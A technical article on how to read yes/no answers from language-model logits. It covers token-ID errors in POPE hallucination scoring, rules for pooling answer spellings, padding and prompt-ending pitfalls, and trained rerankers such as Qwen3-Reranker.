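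|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Llama 2 | 0.7754 | 0.8001 | 0.8001 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | Llama | 0.7074 | 0.8183 | 0.8183 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Mistral | 0.6667 | 0.0000 | 0.8521 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen | 0.6674 | 0.0000 | 0.8457 |

The fixed set of eight tokens works on the two models with a Llama vocabulary. Using only two of those tokens lowers the score by 2.5 points on mPLUG-Owl2 and 11.1 points on InstructBLIP, so the 6.13 points on LLaVA-1.5 is not a general estimate of this error's effect.

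In the Mistral and Qwen vocabularies, the same token IDs belong to other strings, so the rules compare logits that have nothing to do with yes or no. An F1 of 0.00 means there were no true positives. On LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, the eight-token rule labelled every question "no", and the two-token rule labelled every question "yes", which gives an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced split. Both rules are right half the time and are equally uninformative about the model, even though their F1 scores differ by 67 points.

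The result of such a comparison depends on which unrelated string has the higher logit, and it can vary between questions. In a 500-question test with LLaVA-1.6-Mistral's own chat template, the two-token rule had a yes-rate of 0.944 and an F1 of 0.6925.

A score of 0.00 would make most people look for a bug. But 0.667 could be mistaken for the score of a model that really does answer yes to every question, as some early models did, and 0.76 looks like an ordinary score for a mediocre model.

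With tokens from each model's own tokenizer, F1 was between 0.80 and 0.92 across all four models and three splits. It matched to four decimals the score from parsing the written replies, except on InstructBLIP, where the parser failed.

### Does this undermine published results?

Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers that each report a method for reducing hallucination and give baseline and improved scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split. The gains in F1 were 0.70, 0.80, 0.96, 1.60, 5.76 and 10.81 points. The choice of tokens alone changed the score by 6.13 points, more than five of the six gains.

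That comparison shows that a one-point gain between papers can't be interpreted unless the readout is described precisely. It doesn't show that any of the gains is an artefact. None of the six papers states its readout, and Jayakumar and Thilak could not confirm that any of them used the two-token rule. Each gain is also a difference between two scores from the same paper, so it would still hold if both scores came from the same correct readout.

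The rule's origin is also unclear. Jayakumar and Thilak attribute it to POPE's reference evaluator in their code package's README, but not in their paper. POPE's creators matched text instead, and LLaVA's own scoring script does too. A copy of the script is available as *eval pope*.

Published baselines provide some indirect evidence, because the two-token rule should produce high recall, low precision and a high yes-rate. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026), the paper with the gain of 5.76, reports a baseline F1 of 75.06, which is even lower than the audit's two-token score. But the baseline's precision is 78.47 and its recall is 71.93, which implies a yes-rate of about 46%. *VaLiD* (2024), which is not among the six, reports a similar baseline, with an F1 of 77.76 and a yes-rate of 46.1%. Neither baseline has the high yes-rate expected from the two-token rule, so low baselines evidently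 have other causes too.

*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) reports the largest gain, but it gives only F1 for POPE, so this check is impossible. Its baseline F1 of 73.54 is 2.5 points below the audit's two-token score, and comparing the wrong tokens would probably not be enough to explain a baseline that low.

The audit's own reference score of 82.21 comes from a compressed model. Jayakumar and Thilak reduced the weights to 4 bits each to fit the model on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and this changes the logits slightly. They don't know whether the shift would still be 6.13 points at higher precision, and they decline to calculate "corrected" gains by replacing other papers' baselines with 82.21. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, reports 84.2 on the adversarial split, higher than the audit's score and all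 six baselines.

Another group, Yin, Si and Wang (2025), got a closer result in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. They measured an accuracy of 83.6% and a yes-rate of 42.6% for the same model with greedy decoding, which implies an F1 of about 82.3 on a balanced split.

Yin and his co-authors also raised POPE scores in a way that doesn't involve token numbers. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "yes" to only 39.2% of the questions in the random split, so almost anything that pushes it towards "yes" will help. Changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close raised accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6%. Visual contrastive decoding, a published method that compares the model's scores for the image with its scores for a distorted copy, reached 88.6%.

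Jayakumar and Thilak tried nine ways of correcting the model's logits on the adversarial split, most of which lowered the yes logits when some signal suggested that the model was unsure. With the eight-token rule, all nine scored between 0.8104 and 0.8171, below the unmodified model's 0.8221. If they had scored the unmodified model with the two-token rule and the corrected versions with the eight-token rule, all nine corrections would have appeared to gain about five points.

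### A check that takes a minute

Jayakumar and Thilak's 100-question check, which compares the top first token with the candidate set, is worth running once for each combination of model and prompt template. At the audit's speed of about half a second per question, it takes 51 seconds. On LLaVA-1.5, it would have exposed the fault in the two-token rule on the first question. The check can miss rarer omissions. If a missing spelling starts 1% of replies, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in a sample of 100. At 3%, the chance is about 5%. Jayakumar and Thilak therefore also recommend logging the top token for every question in the full run, which adds almost no overhead.

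Only tokens that spell an answer belong in the candidate set. If the top token is "The" or "Based", the answer probably comes later in the reply. Saving the logits of every candidate token is also worthwhile, though the audit's main run did not do this.

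## Combining several spellings into one score

Even when a candidate set contains every spelling a model uses, the readout has to turn several logits into one score for yes and one for no. This was easy on LLaVA-1.5, because either " Yes" or " No" had the highest logit on every question. Other models and prompts can spread the probability over more spellings, and the answer may then depend on how their logits are combined.

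*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the underlying problem. Different ways of writing the same answer share a fixed amount of probability, so the most probable string doesn't always belong to the most probable answer.

### Three rules and a common mistake

Let Y be the set of tokens that count as yes, N the set that count as no, and u_i the logit of token i. The simplest rule compares one token per answer:

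$$m_{\text{single}} = u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$$

The maximum rule compares the best-scoring spelling of each answer:

$$m_{\max} = \max_{i \in Y} u_i - \max_{j \in N} u_j$$

The log-sum-exp rule adds up the probabilities of the spellings and compares the totals:

$$m_{\text{sum}} = \log \sum_{i \in Y} e^{u_i} - \log \sum_{j \in N} e^{u_j} = \log \frac{P(Y)}{P(N)}$$

Passing this last margin through the logistic function gives P(Y) / (P(Y) + P(N)), the two-way probability. A library function for log-sum-exp is safer than typing in the formula directly, which can cause overflow. The largest 16-bit number is 65,504, and the exponential of any logit above about 11 exceeds it. In Jayakumar and Thilak's saved results for the adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5's highest yes and no logits averaged 24.63 and 24.53, both well above that limit.

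Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities to the next token, and the remaining 0.30 to tokens that spell neither answer:

| Spelling | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised, leading space | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Capitalised, no space | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Lowercase, leading space | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Comparing " Yes" with " No" gives a margin of log(0.30/0.25) = +0.18, so the answer is yes. The maximum rule gives the same result, because these are the most probable spellings of each answer. The log-sum-exp rule gives log(0.34/0.36) = −0.06, so the answer is no.

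The probabilities of the spellings should be added, because the spellings are alternatives and only one of them can come first. Adding their log-probabilities instead multiplies the probabilities. As OpenAI explains, summing log-probabilities gives the joint probability of a sequence, which is the right calculation for tokens that follow one another. Applied to the spellings, it gives 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00012 for "yes" and 0.25 × 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.00075 for "no". "No" then leads by a factor of about six, although the summed probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.34 for "yes" and 0.36 for "no".

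This shortcut also lowers the score of the answer with more listed spellings. If " YES" had a probability of 0.001, adding it to the yes list should raise the score for yes very slightly, but it makes the product a thousand times smaller. Adding raw logits has the opposite bias when the logits are positive, because an extra spelling with a logit of 15 raises its answer's score by 15, however improbable the spelling is.

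### What the maximum and the sum estimate

The maximum rule estimates what greedy decoding would write first, which in the example is always " Yes". The log-sum-exp rule estimates how often each answer would come up if the program sampled the first token. Out of 100 samples, about 34 would start with a spelling of yes, 36 with a spelling of no and 30 with something else.

Jayakumar and Thilak argue against summing because it gives weight to spellings that the model never produces and so departs from the decoder's rule. This is a good argument when the aim is to reproduce greedy answers, as it was in their audit. It is weaker when the aim is to estimate a probability, because a 5% chance of the spelling " no" contributes 5 percentage points to the probability of the answer no.

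The sum matches sampling only at a temperature of 1. The program divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the leading tokens. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability in the example and then rescales the results. Before rescaling, yes has 0.0908 and no has 0.0686, so yes would make up 57% of the samples that answer the question. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding and the two rules agree.

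How far apart can they be at a temperature of 1? A sum of n terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large, so

$$\max_{i \in Y} u_i \;\le\; \log \sum_{i \in Y} e^{u_i} \;\le\; \max_{i \in Y} u_i + \log n$$

With four spellings of each answer, the sum can therefore give a different answer from the maximum rule only if the leading yes and no tokens are within log 4 = 1.39 of each other. Many POPE questions are that close. In Jayakumar and Thilak's second pass over the adversarial split, the average gap was 2.07 for correct "yes" answers and 0.70 for wrong ones, and the averages for correct and wrong "no" answers were in between. Reversals would probably be more common among questions the model was already getting wrong.

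Reaching the limit of 1.39 would require all four spellings of the trailing answer to be equally probable while the leading answer had only one spelling with non-negligible probability. Most prompts favour one spelling much more strongly than that. If a single spelling of yes or no has more than half of the total probability, its answer wins under both rules.

### When the readout matches the first token of the reply

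The maximum rule gives the same answer as greedy decoding, except in one kind of tie, if Y and N share no tokens and one of them contains t*, the token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. This follows from Jayakumar and Thilak's theorem.

Since t* has the highest logit in the vocabulary, if it is a spelling of "yes", the highest "yes" logit is at least as high as the highest "no" logit. The rule then returns "yes" unless the two are equal. The same argument applies to "no".

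The exception arises because Jayakumar and Thilak's rule returns "no" in a tie, while greedy decoding picks the lowest-numbered tied token, which may spell yes. On LLaVA-1.5, both return "no" in a tie, because " No" is token 1939 and " Yes" is token 3869. The highest yes and no logits were exactly equal on 8 of the 3,000 questions in the second pass. A readout that counts ties as "yes", like that of Zeng and colleagues, would have differed from greedy decoding on all eight.

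If t* is outside both sets, the theorem guarantees nothing. When t* is a spelling of yes or no that neither set includes, the readout compares two tokens that both scored lower than t*. This happened with the two-token rule on LLaVA-1.5, which agreed with the generated answer on 69% to 77% of the questions, depending on the split. When t* is a word such as "The", there is no generated yes/no answer to match.

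The theorem also covers only one token, so it does not apply to a parser that searches a longer reply, such as Jayakumar and Thilak's, which searched up to six tokens of InstructBLIP's text. It doesn't cover the log-sum-exp rule either. In the example above, the top token, " Yes", is in the candidate set, but the rule still gives the answer no.

### How much probability the answers hold

A two-way probability doesn't show how much of the model's output was about the question. Totals of 0.34 and 0.36 give 0.486, and so do totals of 0.0034 and 0.0036. Valid mass distinguishes the two cases:

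$$M = \frac{\sum_{i \in Y \cup N} e^{u_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{u_k}}$$

It is 0.70 in the first case and 0.007 in the second. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) reports this quantity for each of its twelve topics, along with the average probability of yes. ALMANACS is a benchmark for methods that explain language models' behaviour. It tests whether an explanation helps GPT-4 predict the probability that another model will say yes to a new question, such as whether it would divert power from one building to another in an emergency.

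Mills and colleagues add up the probabilities of "yes-like" tokens and divide by the total probability of yes-like and no-like tokens. The benchmark's prediction target is a probability, so the combining rule affects the benchmark even when it changes no labels. In the example above, the sum rule sets the target at 0.486, while the maximum rule would set it at 0.545. They designed the prompts to raise the valid mass. The prompt for Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, includes a statement that the assistant always gives a simple yes or no, and it ends with "Answer:".

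Valid mass can be low because the candidate set lacks the model's most likely spelling, because the answer comes later in the reply, or because the model is about to refuse. The highest-scoring tokens usually show which of these is the cause.

Valid mass is a different test from the theorem's condition. If six spellings of yes and no each have probability 0.10 and "The" has 0.40, the valid mass is 0.60 but greedy decoding outputs "The". If " Yes" has 0.05 and every other token has less, greedy decoding outputs " Yes" even when the valid mass is under 0.10. Valid mass is therefore worth recording alongside the top token.

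### Candidate sets in published work

Two studies from 2026 use almost the same spellings but combine them differently. Both read True and False rather than yes and no, with five spellings of each word: capitalised and lowercase, each with and without a leading space, and one in all capitals. The sets differ only in whether the all-capitals spelling has a leading space.

*alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Pasa, Najjar and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-sum-exp rule in a task where exactly one of three statements about an image is true. The team computed each statement's margin of True over False with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, and compared the margins. For a photograph of rice and meat, the margin was 5.12 for the correct statement, "Middle Eastern cuisine", and 4.62 for the incorrect "Indian cuisine". Read as log-odds, these correspond to probabilities of 99.4%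 and 99.0%. Because both margins are positive, judging each statement by sign alone would have labelled both true, but comparing the margins ranked them correctly.

Choosing the statement with the highest margin was correct for 94.4% of 500 English development items. Pasa and colleagues also had the model choose among the three statements by number, which was correct for 95.0%. They did not compare log-sum-exp with other ways of pooling, so these scores are not evidence that log-sum-exp works better than taking the maximum.

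Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, average the raw logits of the spellings instead. They study how the rest of a model responds when they alter one of its internal components, and they measure the effect on this margin:

$$m_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y} u_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} u_j$$

Here Y and N are the sets of spellings of True and False, and |Y| and |N| are their sizes. Averaging is useful because if an intervention adds a fixed amount to each logit, the margin changes by the difference between the average amounts added to the Y logits and the N logits.

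Averaging works less well for deciding which answer the model gives. Comparing average logits is equivalent to comparing geometric means of the probabilities, so a spelling that the model almost never uses counts as much as the most likely one. Suppose " Yes" has a probability of 0.90 and two other spellings of yes have 0.0001 each, while the spellings of no have 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01. Greedy decoding outputs " Yes", and about nine in ten samples start with it. But the average log-probability is −6.2 for yes and −4.1 for no, so averaging gives no as the answer.

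Ahmad and colleagues include a pair of statements in their experiments only if the margin favours True on the true statement and False on the false one. This left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. A different rule for combining spellings might have kept a somewhat different selection.

Some studies use synonyms as well as different spellings. In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (March 2026), Lee and Yoshinaga track six words: True, Yes and Correct on one side, and False, No and Incorrect on the other. They average the logits of up to six spellings of each word. They deliberately keep True and Yes as separate scores, and give all six scores, computed at successive layers of the model, to a small trained classifier.

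For Llama 3.2 1B, the classifier judged 73.9% of statements correctly, compared with 50.8% for the model's written answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 90.7%. The classifier used training data and information from many layers, so the improvement can't be credited to the synonyms.

Merging synonyms into one yes score would be riskier than merging spellings. "Correct" is a fair substitute for "yes" after "Is there a dog in the image?", but after "There is no dog in the image, is there?" it probably means no. Synonyms are also more likely to need several tokens. If a tokenizer splits "Incorrect" after "In" and the readout uses only the first token, a reply that begins "In the image, there is a dog" counts towards the no score.

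### Sets of unequal size

Tokenizers can leave one answer with more single-token spellings than the other. Ahmad and colleagues drop any form that takes more than one token, and they average the logits rather than sum them so that margins stay comparable when the sets differ in size. This prevents a longer list from scoring higher just because it is longer, but leaving out a rare spelling still changes the average. For example, three spellings with logits of 20, 12 and 10 average 14, and without the last one they average 16, so the margin moves by 2 although the model's output is the same.

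The maximum and log-sum-exp rules don't have this problem, because a very improbable spelling hardly affects them. For these rules, the number of spellings matters less than how much probability the missing spellings hold. If the tokenizer in the running example had no single token for " no", the totals would be 0.34 for yes and 0.31 for no, and the log-sum-exp answer would change to yes. The maximum rule's answer would stay the same, because " No" would still be there.

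Zeng and colleagues found that extra spellings helped one small model and hurt another, so longer lists aren't always better. A sensible way to check a particular model is to apply both rules to the same saved logits and look at the questions where they give different answers.

### Answers of several tokens

When a single spelling takes two tokens, it is correct to add their log-probabilities. Getting the second token's log-probability requires another forward pass, with the first token appended to the prompt. One then adds the probabilities of the different spellings as before.

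Code posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Irrelevant Top Log Probabilities in openai.Completions* ignores capitals and spaces, adds up the probabilities of matching tokens, and handles a partial match such as "vege" by looking for "table" at the next position. It has two errors. First, it multiplies by the log-probability of the first piece instead of its probability. If "vege" has a probability of 0.5 and "table" then has 0.9, the code adds −0.62 to the total when it should add 0.45. Second, the interface returns the probabilities that follow the token the model wrote. If that token was "fruit", the code uses the probability of "table" after "fruit" when it needs the probability after "vege".

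*Inferring from Logits* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested shortcuts that avoid the extra passes. These use only the logits at the first generated position and score a longer answer by the logit of its first token, the logit of its last token, or the average or sum of the logits of all its tokens. Any later tokens are therefore scored at the wrong position. The logit of "table" at the first position measures how likely the reply is to begin with "table", even if "table" comes later in the answer.

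The results on multiple-choice questions were poor for models that follow instructions well. These are accuracies for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the shortcuts scored the text of each option and not its letter:

| Test | Generated answer | First token | Average | Sum | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 70.7 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 20.0 |
| MMLU | 58.9 | 27.0 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 25.0 |
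| ARC | 91.7 | 37.6 | 39.0 | 38.7 | 25.0 |

On MMLU, the shortcuts scored barely better than guessing. They beat generated text on some models without instruction tuning, which often failed to reply in a usable format. With the base version of Mistral 7B v0.3, the first-token rule scored 48.4% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 21.6% for generated text.

These problems don't arise when "yes" and "no" are each a single token, because the first token, last token, average and sum all give the same score, read at the right position. Ma and colleagues also found that accuracy on MMLU fell as the options got longer. The results suggest that reading one position may be unreliable if "yes" and "no" are replaced with longer labels, such as "supported by the passage".

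### Tokens that continue into another word

A first token can also begin a different word or phrase. The token "no" can start "none" if the next token is "ne", and " No" can start "No doubt about it, there is a dog". The first case is rare with common words, because a word like "none" usually has its own token, which the model normally uses. No candidate set can resolve the second case, because the meaning depends on the words that follow.

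Checking the next token catches the first problem. The word is complete only if the next token is punctuation, a word with a space before it, or the end-of-text marker. In the forum user's yes/no example, the end-of-text marker had a log-probability of −0.00018 (99.98%) after "Yes", so almost none of the probability of "Yes" belonged to longer replies.

### When an interface returns only the top few tokens

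Commercial interfaces may return only a short list of log-probabilities. OpenAI has since archived the recipe that gives a five-token limit, and contributors to the forum thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* mention a limit of 20. They knew of no way to request log-probabilities for particular tokens. One contributor says that users could once reveal hidden tokens by lowering the scores of the top ones, but that this no longer changes the returned values.

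Different spellings of the same word use up places on the list. In OpenAI's example, a request for the top two categories for a headline about a smartphone returned "Technology" twice, with log-probabilities of 0.0 and −18.75. The forum user with the yes/no question also got two spellings of yes, and "No" didn't appear.

A missing answer still has an upper limit. Let S be the total probability of the listed tokens and p_k the probability of the last one. A missing token can't be more probable than p_k, or it would have made the list, and all the missing tokens together have 1 − S. For r missing spellings of an answer, then,

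$$P(\text{missing spellings}) \le \min(r\,p_k,\; 1 - S)$$

In the forum case, the listed probabilities were 0.9924 for "Yes" and 0.0070 for " Yes". These sum to 0.9993, leaving at most 0.0007 for all spellings of "no" combined. The log-sum-exp margin is therefore at least log(0.9993/0.0007), or about 7.3, and the answer is certainly yes. Treating "No" as having a probability of exactly zero would give the same label but an infinite margin, which would make any average over questions unusable.

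An older OpenAI interface had returned a less one-sided pair of log probabilities to the same user, −0.373 for " Yes" and −1.268 for " No". These are probabilities of 0.689 and 0.281, and the remaining 0.030 could belong to other spellings of either word. The two-way probability of yes is therefore between 0.689 and 0.719. That is precise enough for most purposes, and reporting the interval is more accurate than ignoring the unseen tokens.

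The maximum rule needs less information than the log-sum-exp rule. If an interface returned only the top two tokens in the running example, 0.30 for " Yes" and 0.25 for " No", we could still apply the maximum rule exactly, because every unlisted spelling has a lower probability. We couldn't apply the log-sum-exp rule, because spellings in the unseen 0.45 could give either answer the higher total.

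These limits assume that the interface reports full-vocabulary probabilities. The contributor who described the hidden tokens also claims that OpenAI leaves out some special tokens, such as one that starts a call to an outside program, and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the true probabilities were 0.5 for yes, 0.2 for no and 0.3 for such a token, the interface would show 0.71 and 0.29. The margin would be correct, but the valid mass would appear to be 1.0 instead of 0.7.

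Rescaling over the returned list alone would be worse, because S would always be 1 and a missing answer would seem impossible. The two probabilities in the forum case added up to slightly less than 1, so that wasn't happening there. If the returned probabilities repeatedly add up to exactly 1, the limit based on 1 − S is unsafe. The limit based on p_k still works for the margin, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the tokens or the ratios between them.

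## Why the first generated position is read, and how to find it

All the rules for combining spellings work on a single row of logits, so the program has to pick the right row first. A model returns one row for every token it receives, and every row contains scores for "Yes" and "No". A program that takes the wrong row therefore still gets a margin and a probability that look normal.

### The row that scores the answer

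Suppose a tokenizer splits the prompt "Ice melts? Answer:" into five tokens. Python counts from 0, so the model returns rows 0 to 4:

| Row | Token at that position | Token that the row scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Ice" | " melts" |
| 1 | " melts" | "?" |
| 2 | "?" | " Answer" |
| 3 | " Answer" | ":" |
| 4 | ":" | the first token of the reply |

The scores for the answer are in row 4, at the last token of the prompt. For a prompt of S tokens, this is row S − 1 in the notation of *BTZSC* (2026), a text classification benchmark, and `logits[:, -1, :]` in PyTorch. Each row depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so only row 4 depends on the whole prompt.

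Later rows also depend on the reply. Once the model has written " Yes", the next row scores what could follow it, such as a comma or the end-of-text marker. The choice between yes and no is made at the position where the answer begins, which is the first generated position unless the reply opens with other words.

It is easy to read the wrong row when a program appends the answer to the prompt. If " Yes" is the sixth token, the last row is row 5, but the score for " Yes" is still in row 4. Code in a vLLM forum thread, *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, uses the general rule that the scores for output token i, counting from 0, are in row (prompt length + i − 1). In the thread, log-probabilities from vLLM, a program for serving models, differed from those from Hugging Face's Transformers library by less than 1% in relative terms, which would matter only for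 answers that are almost tied.

The `generate` function in Transformers does this indexing itself. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* explains that the function can return one table of scores per generated token, so the first table is for the first generated position.

### Padding

Programs usually run several prompts in a batch and add padding tokens to the shorter ones to make all the lengths equal. If the five-token prompt shares a batch with an eight-token prompt and the padding goes on the right, the shorter prompt's last row is row 7, which holds the scores for what comes after a padding token. Hugging Face warns that language models are not trained to continue from padding and tells users to pad on the left, so that every prompt ends in the last column.

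With right padding, `logits[:, -1, :]` is correct only for the longest prompts in each batch. The same question can then get different answers depending on which other questions are in its batch. Running a few questions one at a time and comparing their margins with those from the batched run will expose the error.

The libraries only partly protect against padding on the wrong side. Transformers' *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* changed the text-generation pipeline to pad on the left automatically, because tokenizers pad on the right by default. It also improved the check for right padding in `generate`. But many logit readouts bypass both and call the model directly, so the programmer has to set the padding side.

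Right padding also works if one reads each prompt at its own last real token, row 4 in the example, because padding on the right cannot affect earlier rows. With left padding, models that use absolute position numbers, such as GPT-2, need the numbering to start at the first real token.

### How the prompt ends

In a chat prompt, the last token should belong to the opening of the assistant's turn. The Transformers library adds that opening only if the caller sets `add_generation_prompt=True`. Without it, the last row of logits is for the token after the end of the user's turn, which is most likely the marker for a new turn. "Yes" and "No" are both very improbable there, so the valid mass will be close to zero. The two-way probability can still look normal because it only compares the two answers with each other.

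Shortening a long prompt can have the same effect, because cutting tokens from the end removes the assistant's opening first. Qwen's example code for Qwen3-Reranker, a model that scores search results, avoids this by shortening the query and document to leave room for the fixed opening and ending before adding them.

A trailing newline is harder to see and often comes from a multi-line Python string whose closing quotes are on their own line. After the newline, the natural first token is "Yes" without the space, so a readout that uses only " Yes" and " No" compares two unlikely spellings, as the two-token rule did on LLaVA-1.5.

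Deleting all trailing whitespace isn't safe, because many chat templates are supposed to end in a line break. The Qwen3-Reranker prompt ends in two. Some tokenizers have a single token for two line breaks, so removing one break changes the prompt's last token. The simplest check is to print the last few token IDs and compare them with those of a prompt known to be right.

Qwen's official code for Transformers puts one line break between the instruction, the query and the document, while its official code for vLLM puts two. The vLLM version also seems to close the user's turn twice, once through the chat template and once through an ending that the code adds by hand. Scores from the two versions therefore come from slightly different prompts.

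### Raw and processed scores

`generate` can change the logits before it picks a token. Two of its outputs, `scores` and `logits`, are easy to confuse. According to Hugging Face's documentation for version 5.9.0, `scores` contains the processed values and `logits` the unprocessed ones. The change that introduced `logits`, Transformers' *ENH*, mentions yes/no questions as a reason for having it.

Temperature is the least harmful kind of processing because it never changes the sign of the margin. At a temperature of 0.7, a margin of 1.5 becomes 2.14 and the two-way probability rises from 0.82 to 0.895. In Transformers, temperature has no effect unless sampling is on.

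Top-k filtering keeps the k highest logits and sets the rest to minus infinity. Hugging Face gives 5 to 50 as the usual range for k. If " Yes" is among the k highest and " No" is not, the margin is infinite. If neither is, the program subtracts minus infinity from minus infinity and gets "not a number". That value never counts as greater than zero, so a program that records "yes" for positive margins and "no" for everything else will record "no".

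A repetition penalty can reverse an answer, even under greedy decoding, because it lowers the logits of tokens that have already occurred. In Transformers, these include the tokens of the prompt unless the user excludes them. The penalty divides positive logits, so its effect depends on their size and not just on the difference between them.

The prompt that Giovannotti and Gammerman used for BoolQ shows how this could go wrong, although they worked from the logits themselves. Its last line is "Yes or No? Answer:". The readout compares the space-prefixed tokens " Yes" and " No", but in Llama 2's vocabulary the "Yes" that starts this line is a different token, without the space. A repetition penalty would therefore lower " No", which appears in the prompt, and leave " Yes" unchanged. Suppose the logits are 19.5 for " Yes" and 21.0 for " No", a margin of −1.5. A penalty of 1.1 reduces 21.0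 to 19.1, which makes the margin +0.4 and changes the answer from no to yes.

According to the guide to V1, vLLM's current engine, log-probabilities now come by default from the model's raw output, before temperature or penalties are applied. The `--logprobs-mode` setting switches to processed values, and both raw and processed values are also available as logits.

Code that assumes the other default can give a wrong answer without raising an error. Qwen's vLLM example allows the model to write only "yes" or "no", requests 20 log-probabilities and assigns −10 to either word if it is missing from the list. Neither can be missing if the list covers only the two allowed tokens, but raw values are listed for the 20 most likely tokens in the whole vocabulary, so either can be. If the list gives −12 for "yes" and omits "no", the code assigns −10 to "no" and treats it as the more likely answer,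 although it must be less likely. This can happen only when both words are very improbable, which probably means that something is wrong with the prompt.

*Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) avoided missing values by allowing only the answer tokens and reading the processed log-probabilities. It also set temperature, top-p and top-k explicitly to override the model's defaults. In the multiple-choice runs, all 230,704 option labels received a value. But probabilities computed after this restriction always sum to 1 over the answer tokens, so they can't show whether the model put little probability on those tokens before the restriction.

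### Models trained to answer at this position

A general chat model may start its reply with almost anything. Some models have learned to start with a particular word, so reading the logits at the first generated position matches their training.

The oldest common example is the reranker, which scores each document a search system retrieves against the query. In 2020, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin trained monoT5 to answer "true" or "false" after a prompt that contained the query and the document and ended in "Relevant:". Its score is the two-way probability of "true". Because T5 has a separate decoder, the score comes from the first row of the decoder's logits, not from the last token of the prompt.

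Qwen3-Reranker is a decoder-only successor. Its prompt has three parts:

- a system message that tells the model to "Judge whether the Document meets the requirements" and that "the answer can only be 'yes' or 'no'";
- a user turn with three fields labelled Instruct, Query and Document, where the default instruction is "Given a web search query, retrieve relevant passages that answer the query";
- the opening of the assistant's turn, followed by an empty reasoning block and two line breaks.

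The code pads on the left, takes the last row and reads two tokens, lowercase "yes" and "no" without a space:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{u_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{u_{\text{yes}}} + e^{u_{\text{no}}}}$$

For the query "What is the capital of China?", Qwen's reported margin is 7.625 (a score of 0.9995) for a sentence naming Beijing and −11.375 (a score of 0.00001) for a passage about gravity.

*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints the formula with probabilities in the exponents, where the code has logits. The printed formula can only produce scores between 1/(e + 1) ≈ 0.27 and e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, so anyone who implements it from the paper will get scores that don't match the released model's.

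They trained the model on pairs labelled "yes" or "no" with the loss

$$L = -\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt})$$

where p is the full-vocabulary probability. The loss is small only if the right word gets nearly all of the probability, so training penalises other spellings and other opening words as well as the wrong answer. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) extends the method to images and video with the same system message.

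The score also has a simple geometric form. Each logit is the product of the model's final internal vector h and a weight vector for that token, so the margin is

$$u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}} = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})^{\top} h$$

The readout is therefore a linear classifier, and a server can discard the weights for every token except "no" and "yes". The configuration in vLLM's *Qwen3 Reranker* does this by building a classifier from those two tokens. This classifier gives the same margin, but the server can't compute the valid mass without the other logits.

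Google trained its content filter ShieldGemma to begin the reply with "Yes" for a policy violation and "No" otherwise. The two adjustable constants in its score are T and α:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/T} + \alpha}{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/T} + e^{\ell_{\text{No}}/T} + 2\alpha}$$

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the token. The formula has one term per answer, so a lowercase "yes" is not counted. T acts as a temperature, and α pulls the score towards 0.5, most strongly when both words are improbable. With T = 1 and α = 0.1, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.83, while 0.009 and 0.001 give 0.52. The plain two-way probability is 0.9 in both cases.

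*Generative Verifiers* (2024), by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, applies the idea to checking answers. Its models receive a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" In the direct version, the score is the full-vocabulary probability of "Yes" at the next position. The training data pair correct solutions with "Yes" and incorrect ones with "No", so other words should get very little probability, and the two-way probability would be almost the same.

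Training of this kind makes one spelling dominant at one position after one template. It doesn't guarantee the same behavior with a different prompt, that the answer is right, or that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. Qwen found that leaving out the task instruction lowered retrieval performance by about 1% to 5% in most scenarios, and recommends writing instructions in English because most training instructions were in English.

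Liu and colleagues compared trained rerankers with an untrained general model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 12 image-search tasks. They took the top 16 candidates from a retriever and measured hit@1, the share of queries whose top-ranked candidate was correct. For Qwen, they added the probabilities of "yes" and "Yes" and, separately, those of "no" and "No". They also asked it to choose among all 16 candidates at once, by letter.

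| Ranking | hit@1 |
|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 74.85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained, one yes/no question per candidate | 69.50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained, one choice among 16 | 76.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-Reranker-2B, trained, one yes/no question per candidate | 74.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B, trained, one yes/no question per candidate | 78.36 |

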